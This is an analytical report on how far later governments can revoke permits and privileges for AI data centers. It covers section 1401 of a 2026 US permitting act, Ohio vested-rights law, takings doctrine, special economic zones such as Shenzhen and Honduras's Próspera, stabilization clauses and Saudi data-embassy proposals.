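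## Whether a later government can take an approval back

A state that pauses permits, as New York has, can hold back data centers that still lack approval. Stopping a campus is harder once its owner holds every approval and has spent billions of dollars relying on them. A later government's power to revoke federal approvals now depends mainly on section 1401 of the 2026 permitting act. For local zoning, that power depends on state vested-rights law, which can let a developer finish a project under the rules in force when officials approved it and work began.

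### A promise to wind developers

Section 1401 is a reaction to the Trump administration's treatment of wind power. The administration cancelled the approval of Lava Ridge, a wind farm planned for Idaho, and ordered offshore wind projects that had all their permits to stop work. In *When "No Permit Needed" Becomes Permanent*, Jaramillo (2026) quotes Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, who said the provisions are "meant to deter what Trump is doing to wind right now."

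Faster permits do little for a wind developer if a president can cancel them. Legal Planet's *Permit Certainty*, which discusses the SPEED Act, an earlier House bill, asks why supporters of clean energy would accept any permitting deal that leaves presidents that power. According to Heatmap News' *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026), the senators designed the project certainty section to stop presidents from discriminating against projects they dislike.

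Congress wrote the protection to cover every kind of project that has a sponsor outside the federal government, so an AI data center's wetland permit gets the same protection as a wind farm's.

### What agencies may no longer do

Under the November text of the section, quoted by Bookbinder (2026) in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, a federal agency may not revoke, suspend, reopen or "materially alter" a federal approval. It also may not interfere with a project's construction or its "operation at normal capacity".

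The November text protects approvals in effect on or after November 6, 2026, while the September draft used September 16. A permit from 2023 qualifies if it was still in force on November 6, and so does one that an agency grants in 2030. The September draft protected operation at "full capacity", as Sankar (2026) notes in *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits*. The November text uses "normal" instead, which gives an agency slightly more room because few plants normally run at full capacity.

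For the imagined gigawatt campus, the protected approvals would include an Army Corps wetland permit and a license for any reactor on the site. A lease of federal land may also count, because the Senate's November amendment includes leases in its definition of "authorization" for environmental reviews. Section 1401 restrains federal agencies, so the state and county keep whatever power they had to revoke their own approvals, such as the state's air permit and the county's zoning decision.

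Federal agencies can still act on several grounds:

| Ground | What the agency can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court decision | Change or withdraw the approval to comply | Somebody outside the government usually has to sue first |
| Fraud, a breach of the permit's terms, or a violation of law | Act against the approval | The agency must prove it |
| Harm to life, property, human health or the environment | Prevent the harm | The harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", and the response "narrowly tailored" |
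| Another law or regulation | Take action "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation" | Lawyers disagree about how much this covers |

The November amendment added human health and the environment to the third ground, but it also added the word "immediate". Earthjustice (2026) argues that "immediate" would exclude projects that slowly raise cancer risks. Flooding that might happen in a future storm could also be hard to include.

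The agency carries the burden of proof. Jaramillo describes the standard in the September draft as high. The SPEED Act required "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". Under a demanding standard, an agency can be right about the facts and still lose because its evidence isn't strong enough.

A permit holder can sue an agency that breaks these rules. Bureaucracy Times' *Under $1 Billion, Unless Somebody Wins a Lawsuit* (2026) lists the remedies as reinstatement of the permit, attorneys' fees, delay costs and damages. The September draft set compensation at 25 to 50 percent of the developer's costs. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from legal scholars (2026) to House leaders, gives a range of 50 to 100 percent of construction costs, but for permit denials under section 1402, which protects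 certain types of project from unfair treatment while they wait for a decision.

Only individual project sponsors can bring these suits, so section 1401 mostly protects developers from agencies that tighten their permits. If an agency loosens a permit instead, the developer has no reason to sue, and its neighbors can't use section 1401 to restore the old terms.

### The dispute over "any applicable law"

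Seventeen state attorneys general wrote to Senate leaders on November 9 asking for changes beyond those in the November amendment, though their own announcement, the California Attorney General's *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026), gives the number as 16. They feared that future administrations would be stuck with "unlawful authorizations that were never subject to challenge or judicial review".

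Earthjustice pointed out that the September draft had no exception for a permit that an earlier administration had issued illegally. For example, the Army Corps might approve a data center campus on a wetland in 2027 after a careless study of flooding, and new officials might conclude in 2029 that the permit broke the law. If the developer had committed no fraud and had kept to the permit's terms, and no flood was imminent, the draft would not let those officials take the permit back.

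The exception for court decisions may not help the new officials much. The government can't sue itself, so they would need a neighbor or an environmental group to have sued already. In this case the 150-day limit for NEPA suits would have expired long before 2029, and even a timely suit would only have sent the study back to the Corps. Bookbinder noted in October that section 1401 would then presumably stop the Corps from changing the permit because of what the corrected study found. By Bookbinder's account of the November text, courts reviewing a wetland permit under the Clean Water Act can order the Corps to fix a defect only if it presents an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment.

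When the attorneys general wrote, the November amendment already contained a broad exception, (b)(1)(F), for action under "any applicable law or regulation". It also contained a new clause stating that nothing in the section "limits or modifies any authority under any applicable law". Read literally, these two additions would leave the section with very little effect. For example, if the Clean Water Act lets the Corps revoke a permit, revoking it is an action under an applicable law, so the exception would cover it.

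The law firm Arnold & Porter answered the attorneys general on November 27. C2ES Action, a climate group that supports the act, commissioned the firm's memorandum, written by Annatoyn, Martel and Shenkman. It analyses the text that the Senate passed and the House then accepted, and makes four main points:

- The section is aimed at changes to the approval itself. Inspecting a site or enforcing a permit's existing terms usually changes nothing in the approval.
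- A fine for breaking the rules rarely stops a project from operating. Even an order to install pollution controls arguably doesn't interfere with "normal" operation, because every project has to obey the law.
- The broad exception lets agencies adopt new rules of general application and apply them to existing projects.
- The section probably protects only final decisions, so an informal or secret approval would remain open to challenge or reversal.

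Earthjustice expects courts to reject such a broad reading of the exception because it would leave the section with no effect. Courts usually assume that Congress meant every part of a statute to do something. If any lawful revocation were exempt, Congress would have had no reason to write the narrow exceptions for fraud and urgent harm, or to promise developers compensation. Earthjustice also expects years of litigation over how much the exception allows. The legal scholars, who wrote after the Senate vote, still thought projects could be shielded from future pollution standards.

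The law professor Eric Biber, writing on Legal Planet, had found the same problem in the SPEED Act, which also combined limits on revocation with an exception for "existing law" and a clause preserving agencies' authority. He concluded that the limits might do almost nothing outside NEPA. If a bill protects permits completely, nobody can act against a permit holder who breaks the law, but a hostile administration will find a violation if the bill allows revocation for a broad range of them. Biber's example was the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which officials had already invoked against wind farms.

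Both camps face the same difficulty. A reading of the exception that lets a later president reopen data center permits also lets the current one cancel wind farms, and protecting the wind farms requires a reading that would equally protect a carelessly issued data center permit.

A court could avoid both results by separating general rules from decisions about one project. Under that reading, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could tighten pollution limits for every gas turbine in the country, including those at existing data centers, but the Corps could not withdraw a single campus's permit. This fits the section's purpose, which was to stop presidents from targeting projects they dislike, and Arnold & Porter's emphasis on "generally applicable" rules. It seems the most likely outcome, though no court has interpreted the section yet. Part of the attorneys general's complaint would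 still apply, because an individual permit that was illegal from the start would be hard to undo.

### When the protected decision is that no permit is needed

The September draft protected permits and also "any determination" by a federal agency that a project needs no further permits. An official can make that determination in a letter, whereas an agency has normally studied the project, set conditions and heard from the public before it issues a permit.

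Jaramillo gives an example, which she credits to former Justice Department environmental lawyer Matthew Littleton, about the gas turbines that power some data centers. Today a large group of turbines counts as a stationary source of air pollution, so the owner needs a permit before construction. The permit sets limits for that site, and the process includes a computer model of where the pollution will go and a public comment period.

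In January 2026 the EPA revised its turbine standards and made it possible to treat portable turbines as "non-road engines", the category for construction equipment. The change takes effect only once the EPA issues another rule that sets emission standards for them as non-road engines. The turbines would then have to meet those standards when they leave the factory and would need no site permit. Later standards generally wouldn't apply to turbines already in service, and most states couldn't set their own.

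Limits on pollution in the surrounding air would still apply, but states meet those through regional plans that don't cap emissions from individual turbines. A state with too much ozone might have to demand cuts from other factories and power plants instead. Monitors that measure a whole region could also miss heavy pollution within a mile or two of the turbines.

A later EPA could reverse the reclassification by writing a new rule. Littleton worries about what happens if the current EPA also sends letters telling particular owners that their turbines need no permit. Those letters would be the kind of determination the draft protected. On November 3, Jaramillo could find no exception for a later change in the law or its interpretation.

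The broad exception, which came a few days later, improves a future EPA's chances. If the agency adopts a rule requiring permits for all such turbines, it can argue that it is acting under an applicable regulation. Its position would be weaker if it wrote to one owner to withdraw the earlier letter, because that looks like the targeting Congress wanted to prevent. The owner's letter might not be protected at all if, as Arnold & Porter thinks, the section covers only final decisions.

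That limit would not help with every finding, however. When the Army Corps formally finds that a site contains no federally protected wetland, the finding generally lasts five years, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such findings are final decisions. If the Corps made a mistake or the site changed, section 1401 could make the finding hard to revise until it expired. Jaramillo suggested protecting findings like these only after agencies publish them, so that outsiders would at least know what to challenge.

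This problem doesn't apply to the xAI turbines in Mississippi for now, because state officials, not the EPA, decided that they needed no permit, and section 1401 protects only federal decisions. A federal letter saying the same thing would be more valuable to the company. It would also keep information from the public, because an owner that needs no air permit doesn't have to file an application showing how many turbines it plans to run.

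### A hypothetical revocation at a $10 billion campus

This case and the next are hypothetical and show how the section might work. The Corps grants a wetland permit for a $10 billion campus in 2027 and revokes it two years later. The owner sues, and the court finds that no exception applied.

If the September draft's range applied, the government would owe between 25 and 50 percent of the developer's costs. For a finished campus, that would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion. For one still under construction, the amount depends on whether "costs" means money already spent. The figures in the table are based on that meaning.

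| Spent when the Corps acts | Compensation at 25 percent | Compensation at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Attorneys' fees and the cost of delay could add to this amount. The Corps would also have to decide whether to revoke the finished campus's permit before it knew how the court would rule. Even if its lawyers put their chance of winning at 80 percent, the expected cost of revoking would be a fifth of the full amount, or $500 million to $1 billion.

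Bookbinder predicts that agencies facing such damages won't even try to use the exceptions. But the money would come from the Judgment Fund rather than the Corps's budget, Bureaucracy Times reports. The fund is a permanent federal account used to pay court judgments without a new vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service thought the bill as introduced could substantially increase payments from the fund. The Congressional Budget Office, which didn't mention the fund, estimated that the whole bill would change the deficit by less than $1 billion over ten years. Losing this one case would cost at least two and a half times that amount.

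A determined administration may be willing to pay. According to the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group cited by Bureaucracy Times, the Trump administration has spent about $3.9 billion from the same fund to prevent development of a dozen offshore wind leases. That amount is within the range for the imagined campus. But the court could also reinstate the permit, in which case the government would have paid the owner and failed to stop the data center.

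The compensation therefore deters a cautious government more than a reckless one. Officials who worry about public money will hesitate to revoke even a permit they believe is unlawful, while officials who mainly want to block a project can decide the damages are worth paying.

### A hypothetical law that stops AI training

Suppose that in 2030 Congress bans training runs above a certain size, and a federal agency orders the same campus to stop one. The owner replies that the campus has all its federal permits and that section 1401 protects its "operation at normal capacity".

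The owner would probably lose. Section 1401 restrains agencies, and no Congress can prevent a later one from passing a conflicting law. The agency would also be acting under an applicable law, which the broad exception allows. It could add that the order covers only one use of the chips. The campus could still run finished models for customers, so the order might not reduce its operation.

The September draft would have given the owner a better argument. Heatmap News reported in October that the draft would have exempted fully permitted projects from future regulations, apparently by accident. A clear act of Congress would still have prevailed. But courts try to give effect to both statutes when two seem to conflict, so the owner could have delayed the order by arguing over how they fit together. Congress can avoid that argument by stating in any AI law that section 1401 does not apply.

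The result changes with the method the government uses:

| Attempt to stop training at the campus | Does section 1401 stand in the way? |
|---|---|
| An agency enforces a new AI statute | Very probably not |
| An agency uses an older law on defense or emergencies | Uncertain; it depends on how courts read the broad exception |
| The Corps revokes the wetland permit because officials object to the training | Very probably yes |
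| A state enforces its own AI law | No, because the section binds only federal agencies |

Critics of fast-tracking want governments to keep the kind of leverage the Corps tried to use. An administration without an AI law might threaten to revoke a company's building permits unless it accepts safety tests. Section 1401 makes that threat much less credible once the company has its permits. The threat was already weak, since a court could strike down a revocation that had nothing to do with water. But a company with $10 billion at stake might have given in rather than go to court.

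The exception for older laws is harder to judge. A president might claim that an existing defense law allows the government to halt a dangerous training run while Congress is still debating. If courts read the exception literally, section 1401 adds no obstacle, and the only question is whether the older law grants that power. If they read it narrowly, the government could face a claim for billions of dollars for acting quickly in an emergency. It might then rely on the exception for urgent harm, but it would have to prove that the danger from a model still in training was immediate and specific. Few AI risks would be easy to prove that way before the model had done any damage.

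### Vested rights in Trenton, Ohio

State law often protects developers from towns through vested rights, though Section 1401 does not. In *Prologis v. Trenton, Ohio*, the industrial property company Prologis had approval for a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton before voters imposed a 25-megawatt cap.

A town can normally change its zoning at any time, and the new rule applies to everyone who has not yet acquired a vested right. States differ on when a right vests. In many, the developer must have a valid permit and have spent substantial money or done substantial work in good faith. California is strict about the permit. In 1976 its Supreme Court ruled against the developer Avco, which had spent more than $2 million preparing a coastal site, because Avco had no building permit when the law changed.

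Ohio protects developers earlier. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), its Supreme Court held that an owner who applies for a building permit that complies with the current zoning is entitled to it, even if the city changes the zoning before issuing the permit. Under that rule, the date and contents of Prologis's application matter more than how much concrete it had poured.

Prologis and the city could also disagree about what vested. If the approved plans specified 250 megawatts, Prologis can argue that its right includes that much power, because a data center with a tenth of the capacity would be a different project. The city can argue that it approved buildings on a piece of land, and that a limit on electricity regulates how the owner runs them. Ohio law also distinguishes general rules from decisions about particular projects. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters can't use a referendum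 to overturn a city's administrative approval of a site plan. A cap for all data centers looks like a general rule, but a court might see it differently if only one project was large enough to be affected.

If Prologis wins the dispute over megawatts, other Ohio towns would find it much harder to shrink data centers they have already approved. Voters could still cut an approved data center's power if the city wins, which would give towns some of the continuing leverage that the AI Now Institute seeks through conditional use permits.

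Vesting rules make a fast approval harder to undo. A county that takes two years to decide can still change its zoning in the meantime. If the state forces a decision within 60 days, the developer's rights may vest before officials know what rules they want. With by-right approval in a state like Ohio, those rights can vest even sooner, because the developer may acquire them by filing an application that fits the existing rules.

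Some developers also get this protection by contract. Several states let a local government sign a development agreement that freezes its land-use rules for a project for a set number of years, much as a stabilization clause does for a foreign investor. California passed a law allowing these agreements after Avco lost its case.

A vested right is a right to use land in a certain way. It does not usually exempt the owner from later fire codes or other safety rules, and zoning approval does not grant permission to train a particular model. If Ohio passed a law on frontier AI, Prologis or its tenants could hardly claim that a vested right to a building exempted them from it.

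### When the government has to pay

An owner whom vested rights don't protect may still claim that a new rule takes its property. The Constitution requires compensation for some regulations as well as for outright seizure. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that removes all economic use of a piece of land usually counts as a taking. If some economic use remains, courts apply the *Penn Central* test of 1978, which considers how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

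Owners usually lose under that test. Long before it existed, in 1915, the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking at an existing brickyard without compensation, although the owner said the ban cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of 92.5 percent. Trenton's cap cuts the data center's power by 90 percent, to 25 megawatts, but a data center of that size is still a valuable use of land, so the cap would not cause a total loss.

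A ban on large training runs would be even harder to challenge as a taking, because the owner could use the building and chips for other work. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court also warned that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make the goods worthless, and AI chips are goods rather than land. But if the government seized the chips, it would generally have to pay for them.

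A successful takings claim normally leads to compensation but leaves the rule in force, so it makes strict regulation more expensive without preventing it. Section 1401 can give a permit holder more, because a court can also restore the permit.

### Which rulings would settle it, and what Congress can undo

The most important ruling would define the exception for "any applicable law or regulation", and it may well come in a lawsuit over a wind farm. A wind developer whose permit the Trump administration cancels has good reason to sue under section 1401, and the government would probably answer that some other law allowed the cancellation. If the developer won because the court read the exception narrowly, data center owners could cite the decision against the next administration. A government victory would make permits for both wind farms and data centers easier to revoke.

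Courts would also have to decide whether an informal letter stating that no permit is needed counts as a protected decision, and whether "operation at normal capacity" covers a particular use of a building, such as training AI models. Appeals courts in different regions may disagree. If they did, the answer would depend on the campus's location until the Supreme Court ruled on the question.

Some permits expire without any ruling, and an agency can usually set new terms when the owner applies to renew them. The 2026 act makes renewals less frequent. Joule Post reports that nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act now last ten years instead of five. According to Bookbinder, individual permits to discharge water also go from five years to ten, and many states already let expired ones continue indefinitely if the holder applied for renewal in time.

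Congress can repeal section 1401 or exempt AI rules from it whenever it has the votes. This limits how far the act can bind a later government, but passing legislation is slower than having an agency revoke a permit, and a president who wants more data centers can veto it. Repeal also wouldn't automatically cancel compensation the government already owed, because a general federal statute preserves such liabilities unless Congress expressly ends them.

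Contractual obligations can also survive a repeal. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favorable accounting rules to investors who took over failing savings banks, and Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but the government had to pay for breaking its promises. A data center developer with a federal lease that promised fixed rules could make the same claim if Congress repealed section 1401.

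## What special economic zones show about lasting privileges

In *Winstar*, the US government had to pay for changing a law it had promised to keep. Governments that create special economic zones have made similar promises for decades, and some later governments have tried to get out of them. In its *World Investment Report 2019*, the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies, almost half of them in China.

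Most zones offer lower taxes and customs duties, and few were designed for data centers. But like data center developers, zone investors build things they can't move, relying on rules that a later government may dislike. That government's remaining power depends on what the state exempted, who can end the exemption, and what ending it costs.

### China kept the land and phased out the tax rate

China opened its first zones in 1980, at Shenzhen and three other places on its southern coast. Foreign companies there paid 15 percent income tax and could import equipment duty-free. They could also hire workers on contracts, while Chinese state companies gave people jobs for life.

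The state gave up less than these terms suggest. It owned the land and sold only fixed-term rights to use it, which Shenzhen first auctioned in 1987. The Communist Party chose the zone's leaders, and state banks controlled most of the credit. So officials could pressure factory owners without changing the zone's rules.

Some of the exemptions ended because the rest of the country adopted them. Labor contracts became national policy in 1986, and a constitutional amendment in 1988 allowed sales of land-use rights everywhere. The zones' low tax rate lasted much longer. Chinese companies outside the zones faced a standard rate of 33 percent. In the mid-1990s, the economist Hu Angang publicly attacked the zones' privileges as unfair.

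In March 2007 the legislature adopted a single tax rate of 25 percent, starting on January 1, 2008. Existing companies that paid 15 percent moved up in steps, to 18 percent in 2008, 20 in 2009, 22 in 2010, 24 in 2011 and 25 in 2012. Companies partway through a tax holiday could finish it. The transition lasted five years, the minimum that a group of 54 multinationals had reportedly requested when they asked for five to ten.

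China took 27 years to abolish the rate and almost five more to phase it out. It paid no general compensation, and Shenzhen kept growing. The government still allowed some exceptions, including a new tax holiday for high-tech companies in the original zones. A one-party state that owns the land can change an investor's terms more easily than most governments can, so withdrawing a privilege would probably be harder elsewhere.

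### Poland bargained and Romania paid

Poland created its zones under a 1994 law, partly to bring jobs to towns whose state factories were failing. Early investors paid no income tax for ten years, then half the normal rate until the zone expired, usually ten years later. When Poland applied to join the European Union, the European Commission objected that uncapped tax relief broke the EU's rules on state aid.

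Poland put new investors under stricter rules from 2001. It then negotiated limits for companies that already had permits, and included those limits in the treaty by which it joined the European Union on May 1, 2004.

| Company with an old permit | What it could keep |
|---|---|
| Large, with a permit from before 2000 | Tax relief worth up to 75 percent of its eligible investment |
| Large, with a permit from 2000 | Up to 50 percent |
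| Large, in the car industry | Up to 30 percent |
| Medium-sized | The old exemption until the end of 2010 |
| Small | The old exemption until the end of 2011 |

Suppose a large electronics maker got its permit in 1999 and invested €100 million. It could save at most €75 million in tax from January 2001 onward, however many years its exemption had left. The original promise had no maximum. Poland also set up a fund that could return some of the extra tax to companies as support for new investment.

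Romania faced the same EU rules and handled them worse. In 1999 it promised ten years of tax and customs breaks to investors in a poor part of Bihor County. Two brothers with Swedish citizenship, Ioan and Viorel Micula, built food and drink factories there. Romania withdrew most of the breaks in February 2005, about four years early, and the brothers brought a claim under the Sweden–Romania investment treaty.

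Such treaties let foreign investors take a state to international arbitration, where a panel, usually of three arbitrators, can order it to pay damages. In 2013 the panel awarded the Miculas and their companies 376 million lei, then about €82 million, plus interest. The majority accepted that Romania had good reasons to end the breaks, but found that it had undermined the investors' legitimate expectations and had failed to tell them in time that the breaks would end. The European Commission then ruled that paying the award would be illegal state aid, and an EU court upheld that decision in 2024.

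Investors in Poland had treaties too, so treaties alone don't explain the different results. Poland gave companies a known limit and several years to adjust, and it could blame the EU for the change. A government that wants to tighten the terms for existing data centers could copy that approach, though few have an outside authority they could blame as easily.

Poland's experience also shows that tax privileges may outlast their original expiry dates. The government extended the country's zones twice, the second time to the end of 2026, and in 2018 it offered similar tax relief to qualifying investments anywhere in Poland.

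### Honduras promised fifty years

Honduras offered much more than tax relief. Its Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials) could collect their own taxes, write many of their own regulations and use separate courts or arbitrators. The best-known zone, Próspera, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The American company Honduras Próspera developed it with backing from Silicon Valley investors.

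The zones' legal basis was disputed from the beginning. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier version in October 2012, and two months later Congress removed four judges who had opposed it, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a report hostile to the zones. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and passed the ZEDE law that year. In 2014 the court's constitutional chamber unanimously upheld the new version.

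The company's main pleading, Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), describes several layers of protection against a later government:

- **Votes.** Repealing the ZEDE law took two-thirds of Congress and, in some cases, a referendum in the zone. Removing the zones from the constitution took two-thirds in two successive sessions.
- **A transition.** After a repeal, existing investors would keep their rights for at least ten years, or longer if a contract said so.
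- **A treaty with Kuwait.** In January 2014 Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors that the zone rules would last at least 50 years. The ZEDE law gave everyone in a zone the best treatment in any Honduran trade agreement, so the company argues that the 50 years apply to it as well.
- **A contract.** The company signed its own legal stability agreement with Honduras in March 2021 and amended it on November 18, ten days before a general election.

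Xiomara Castro won that election after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022 with no votes against. It also started to remove the zones from the constitution but never held the required second vote. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start, so in Honduran law they had never validly existed. Honduras Próspera accuses Castro's government of packing the court before this ruling, and the government's side says the zones' supporters won their own ruling by choosing the judges.

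None of the protections stopped the repeal. The two-thirds requirement is a weak barrier when a new government wins an election on the issue. The treaty protections have been much harder to escape, because a state can't use its own law, even its constitution, to excuse breaching a treaty. So a ruling that the zones never validly existed under Honduran law doesn't automatically cancel a promise Honduras made to another country.

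### Where the Próspera claim stands

In December 2022, the company went to arbitration under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. It had not first challenged the repeal in Honduran courts, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. Mealey's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reports that the original claim was for $10.7 billion and that the tribunal did not require the investors to try local courts first.

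That figure, often rounded up to $10.8 billion, is out of date. In October 2025 the company and its partners asked for their rights back or, failing that, $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harm to their reputation and staff. Their experts estimated that the business was worth $63.7 million and would have been worth $1.69 billion without the government's actions. The smaller claim is still about 4 percent of Honduras's annual GDP.

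Most of the money would cover the company's expected profits, since the experts valued the business by its future income. While a US developer who wins under the 2026 permitting act would get a share of its costs, an investor who wins under a treaty may recover the value of a business it had only begun to build. However, tribunals are often sceptical of forecasts for new ventures.

Honduras mainly objects that the trade agreement lets it protect its essential security interests, and that the founders did not set up Próspera as the ZEDE law required. The second objection could defeat much of the case, because treaties often protect only investments that followed local law. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (March 19, 2026), the tribunal refused to decide these objections separately. It thought that they overlapped too much with the rest of the dispute, and that the security argument might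 not end the claims under the company's own contract. The case continues, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything.

Castro's government also withdrew Honduras from ICSID, effective August 2024, but this did not end the Próspera case, because Honduras had already consented to it. The next president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again on March 6, 2026, and Honduras rejoined on August 16, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). Asfura's government says membership will attract investment. Critics quoted in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) fear that it puts investors ahead of collective rights.

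Próspera is still running. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the zone announced it had appointed a "civil prosecutor". Honduras's attorney general said that his office was considering legal action but that a settlement was still possible. More than four years after the repeal, the zone has no valid basis in national law, but Honduras has neither closed it nor settled what it owes.

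### A promise about laws that nobody has written yet

The company's agreement with Honduras is a form of stabilization clause, a state's promise not to apply later laws to an investor, or to compensate the investor if it does. Oil and mining companies have used these clauses for decades, because a mine can take 20 years to repay its cost and its owner can't move it.

A broadly worded stabilization clause could matter more for AI than any ordinary permit because, unlike a vested right or section 1401, it could exempt a data center's owner from a new law on AI models.

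Suppose a country promises the owner of a gigawatt data center 20 years of stable rules, and after five years its parliament caps the size of training runs. If the promise freezes the law, the owner can argue that the cap doesn't apply to its data center. If the promise only guarantees compensation, the cap applies, but the state has to cover the owner's losses. If the cap costs the owner $1 billion a year, the state could owe $15 billion for the remaining 15 years, before discounting future losses.

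A government can avoid this by stating what the promise doesn't cover. Many newer clauses apply only to taxes, or exclude laws on health, safety and the environment. In a 2008 study for the International Finance Corporation and a UN representative, Andrea Shemberg reviewed 88 contracts and model agreements. The broadest promises came mostly from developing countries, while rich countries rarely exempted investors from new social or environmental laws. Developing countries may have less bargaining power, or may have to offer more because investors trust their courts less.

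The US government is less exposed to such claims over data centers because American companies can't use an investment treaty against their own government, though some foreign owners could. The closest precedent is the Keystone XL oil pipeline, whose permit President Biden revoked in January 2021. Its Canadian developer, TC Energy, claimed more than $15 billion under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because a new agreement had replaced that treaty before Biden acted. The United States has never lost an investor's treaty claim, but the tribunal didn't decide whether a president could revoke such a permit without paying compensation.

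### How long labor law took to return

Exemptions from labor law are a better guide to AI rules than tax breaks are, since a government that loses revenue can still regulate. Several countries promised investors in export zones that some or all of the country's labor law would not apply there, and workers in the zones lost protections that people outside still had.

Namibia reversed its exemption fastest. Its 1995 law on export zones excluded the national Labour Act. Unions objected that this was unconstitutional, and in 1996 the government agreed to apply the act but ban strikes and lockouts in the zones for five years. The ban ended in 2001, about six years after the original exemption, and the full law then applied. The compromise gave investors temporary certainty, and restoring the right to strike required no further vote because the ban had an end date.

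Zimbabwe also excluded its labor law from export zones in 1994, and Parliament restored it in an amendment passed in 2002. A 2016 bill on special economic zones contained a similar exclusion, but President Robert Mugabe returned the bill to Parliament because the clause conflicted with the constitution.

Bangladesh has taken much longer. A 1980 law allowed the government to exempt export zones from labor laws, and the zones barred trade unions. The United States threatened to withdraw trade preferences, and a 2004 law allowed elected worker committees at first and associations later. In 2019, Bangladesh passed a separate labor law for the zones, which allowed workers' associations but kept them separate from unions outside the zones.

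In Namibia, the unions were strong, had allies in the governing party and could invoke a new constitution. In Bangladesh, the zones' own authority helped administer the separate rules, and factory owners had grown used to them. Much of the pressure for change there came from foreign buyers and governments. AI safety rules may lack a group like the Namibian unions, since most of the people they protect don't work at the data center or live near it.

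### When an exemption spreads

Supporters of zones often hope that good rules will spread from the zone to the rest of the country, as labor contracts did from Shenzhen. The World Bank's 2008 review found that this happens in some places. Taiwan, South Korea and Mauritius used zones as part of wider reforms. Tunisia and the Dominican Republic created many jobs in their zones, but the zones did little to change the wider economy.

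The economist Lotta Moberg, in *The Political Economy of Special Economic Zones* (2017), attributes the difference mainly to what politicians gain. A zone lets politicians hand out privileges, and the companies that receive them have reason to support those politicians. Broader reform would end this exchange, because companies would get the same benefits without needing a politician's favor. Moberg thinks China did better partly because local officials competed for investment and benefited when their area grew.

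Governments may also get only modest investment in return. A 2017 World Bank study used satellite images of night lights to estimate growth in 346 zones in 22 countries. Most zones did not grow much faster than the country around them, and their growth tended to slow as they aged. Night lights are a crude measure of output, since a brightly lit factory isn't necessarily productive.

The famous cases are more useful for seeing how a privilege survives than for estimating how often it does, because they are not a random sample. Writers return to Shenzhen because it succeeded and to Honduras because its zones led to a huge claim. Arbitration records contain only disputes that investors thought worth the legal fees, so they miss zones where a company quietly accepted new terms. Zones that failed early often leave little data.

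Reformers who think a country's rules are bad want a zone's exemption to spread, but anyone who wants governments to keep power over AI should worry about that spread as much as about an exemption that never ends. The 2026 permitting act, for example, sped up many permits nationwide without the security commitments proposed for Special Compute Zones.

### Data embassies

In a data embassy, the host country accepts another country's law over a data center on its territory, whereas an ordinary zone changes the host's own rules. The first data embassy came from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if an attack or invasion disables its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the space without Estonia's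 permission.

Saudi Arabia wants to use the idea commercially. On April 14, 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, described in Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). It proposes three types of hub:

- a Private Hub, which DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes as "operated solely by a Guest Country"
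- an Extended Hub, which a company would run under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest country
- a Virtual Hub, where a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state.

The proposal was still a draft under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

If the law passes, Saudi Arabia would give up some legal authority over these sites, and probably some information about what happens inside them. It would keep the land, the water and the power supply, but it would have few threats milder than cutting off a hub's electricity. A cutoff would stop any training run there, along with everything else on the site, and start a dispute with the guest country.

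The guest country could gain the authority over a hub that the host gives up. An agreement that put an American company's hub under US law could let US officials inspect it without asking the host for help each time. But US law has few rules on what AI models a company may train, so a hub in Saudi Arabia under US law could escape Saudi AI rules without coming under equivalent American ones.

How hard it would be to undo a data embassy depends more on its agreement than on the Saudi statute. Saudi Arabia could amend its law at any time, but a treaty with a 30-year term and no early exit would still bind it. Hosts could protect themselves by reserving the right to inspect chips or to apply safety laws in an emergency, and by setting a short notice period for ending the agreement.

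### Land, treaties and expiry dates

The zones that governments found easiest to change did not share a legal form. The main differences were who held the land, whether foreign investors could enforce the guarantee outside the country, and when the guarantee ended.

| Zone | Who held the land | Guarantee to investors | What ending it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, China | The state, which sold rights to use it | Tax rate in ordinary law | A new law and a five-year transition |
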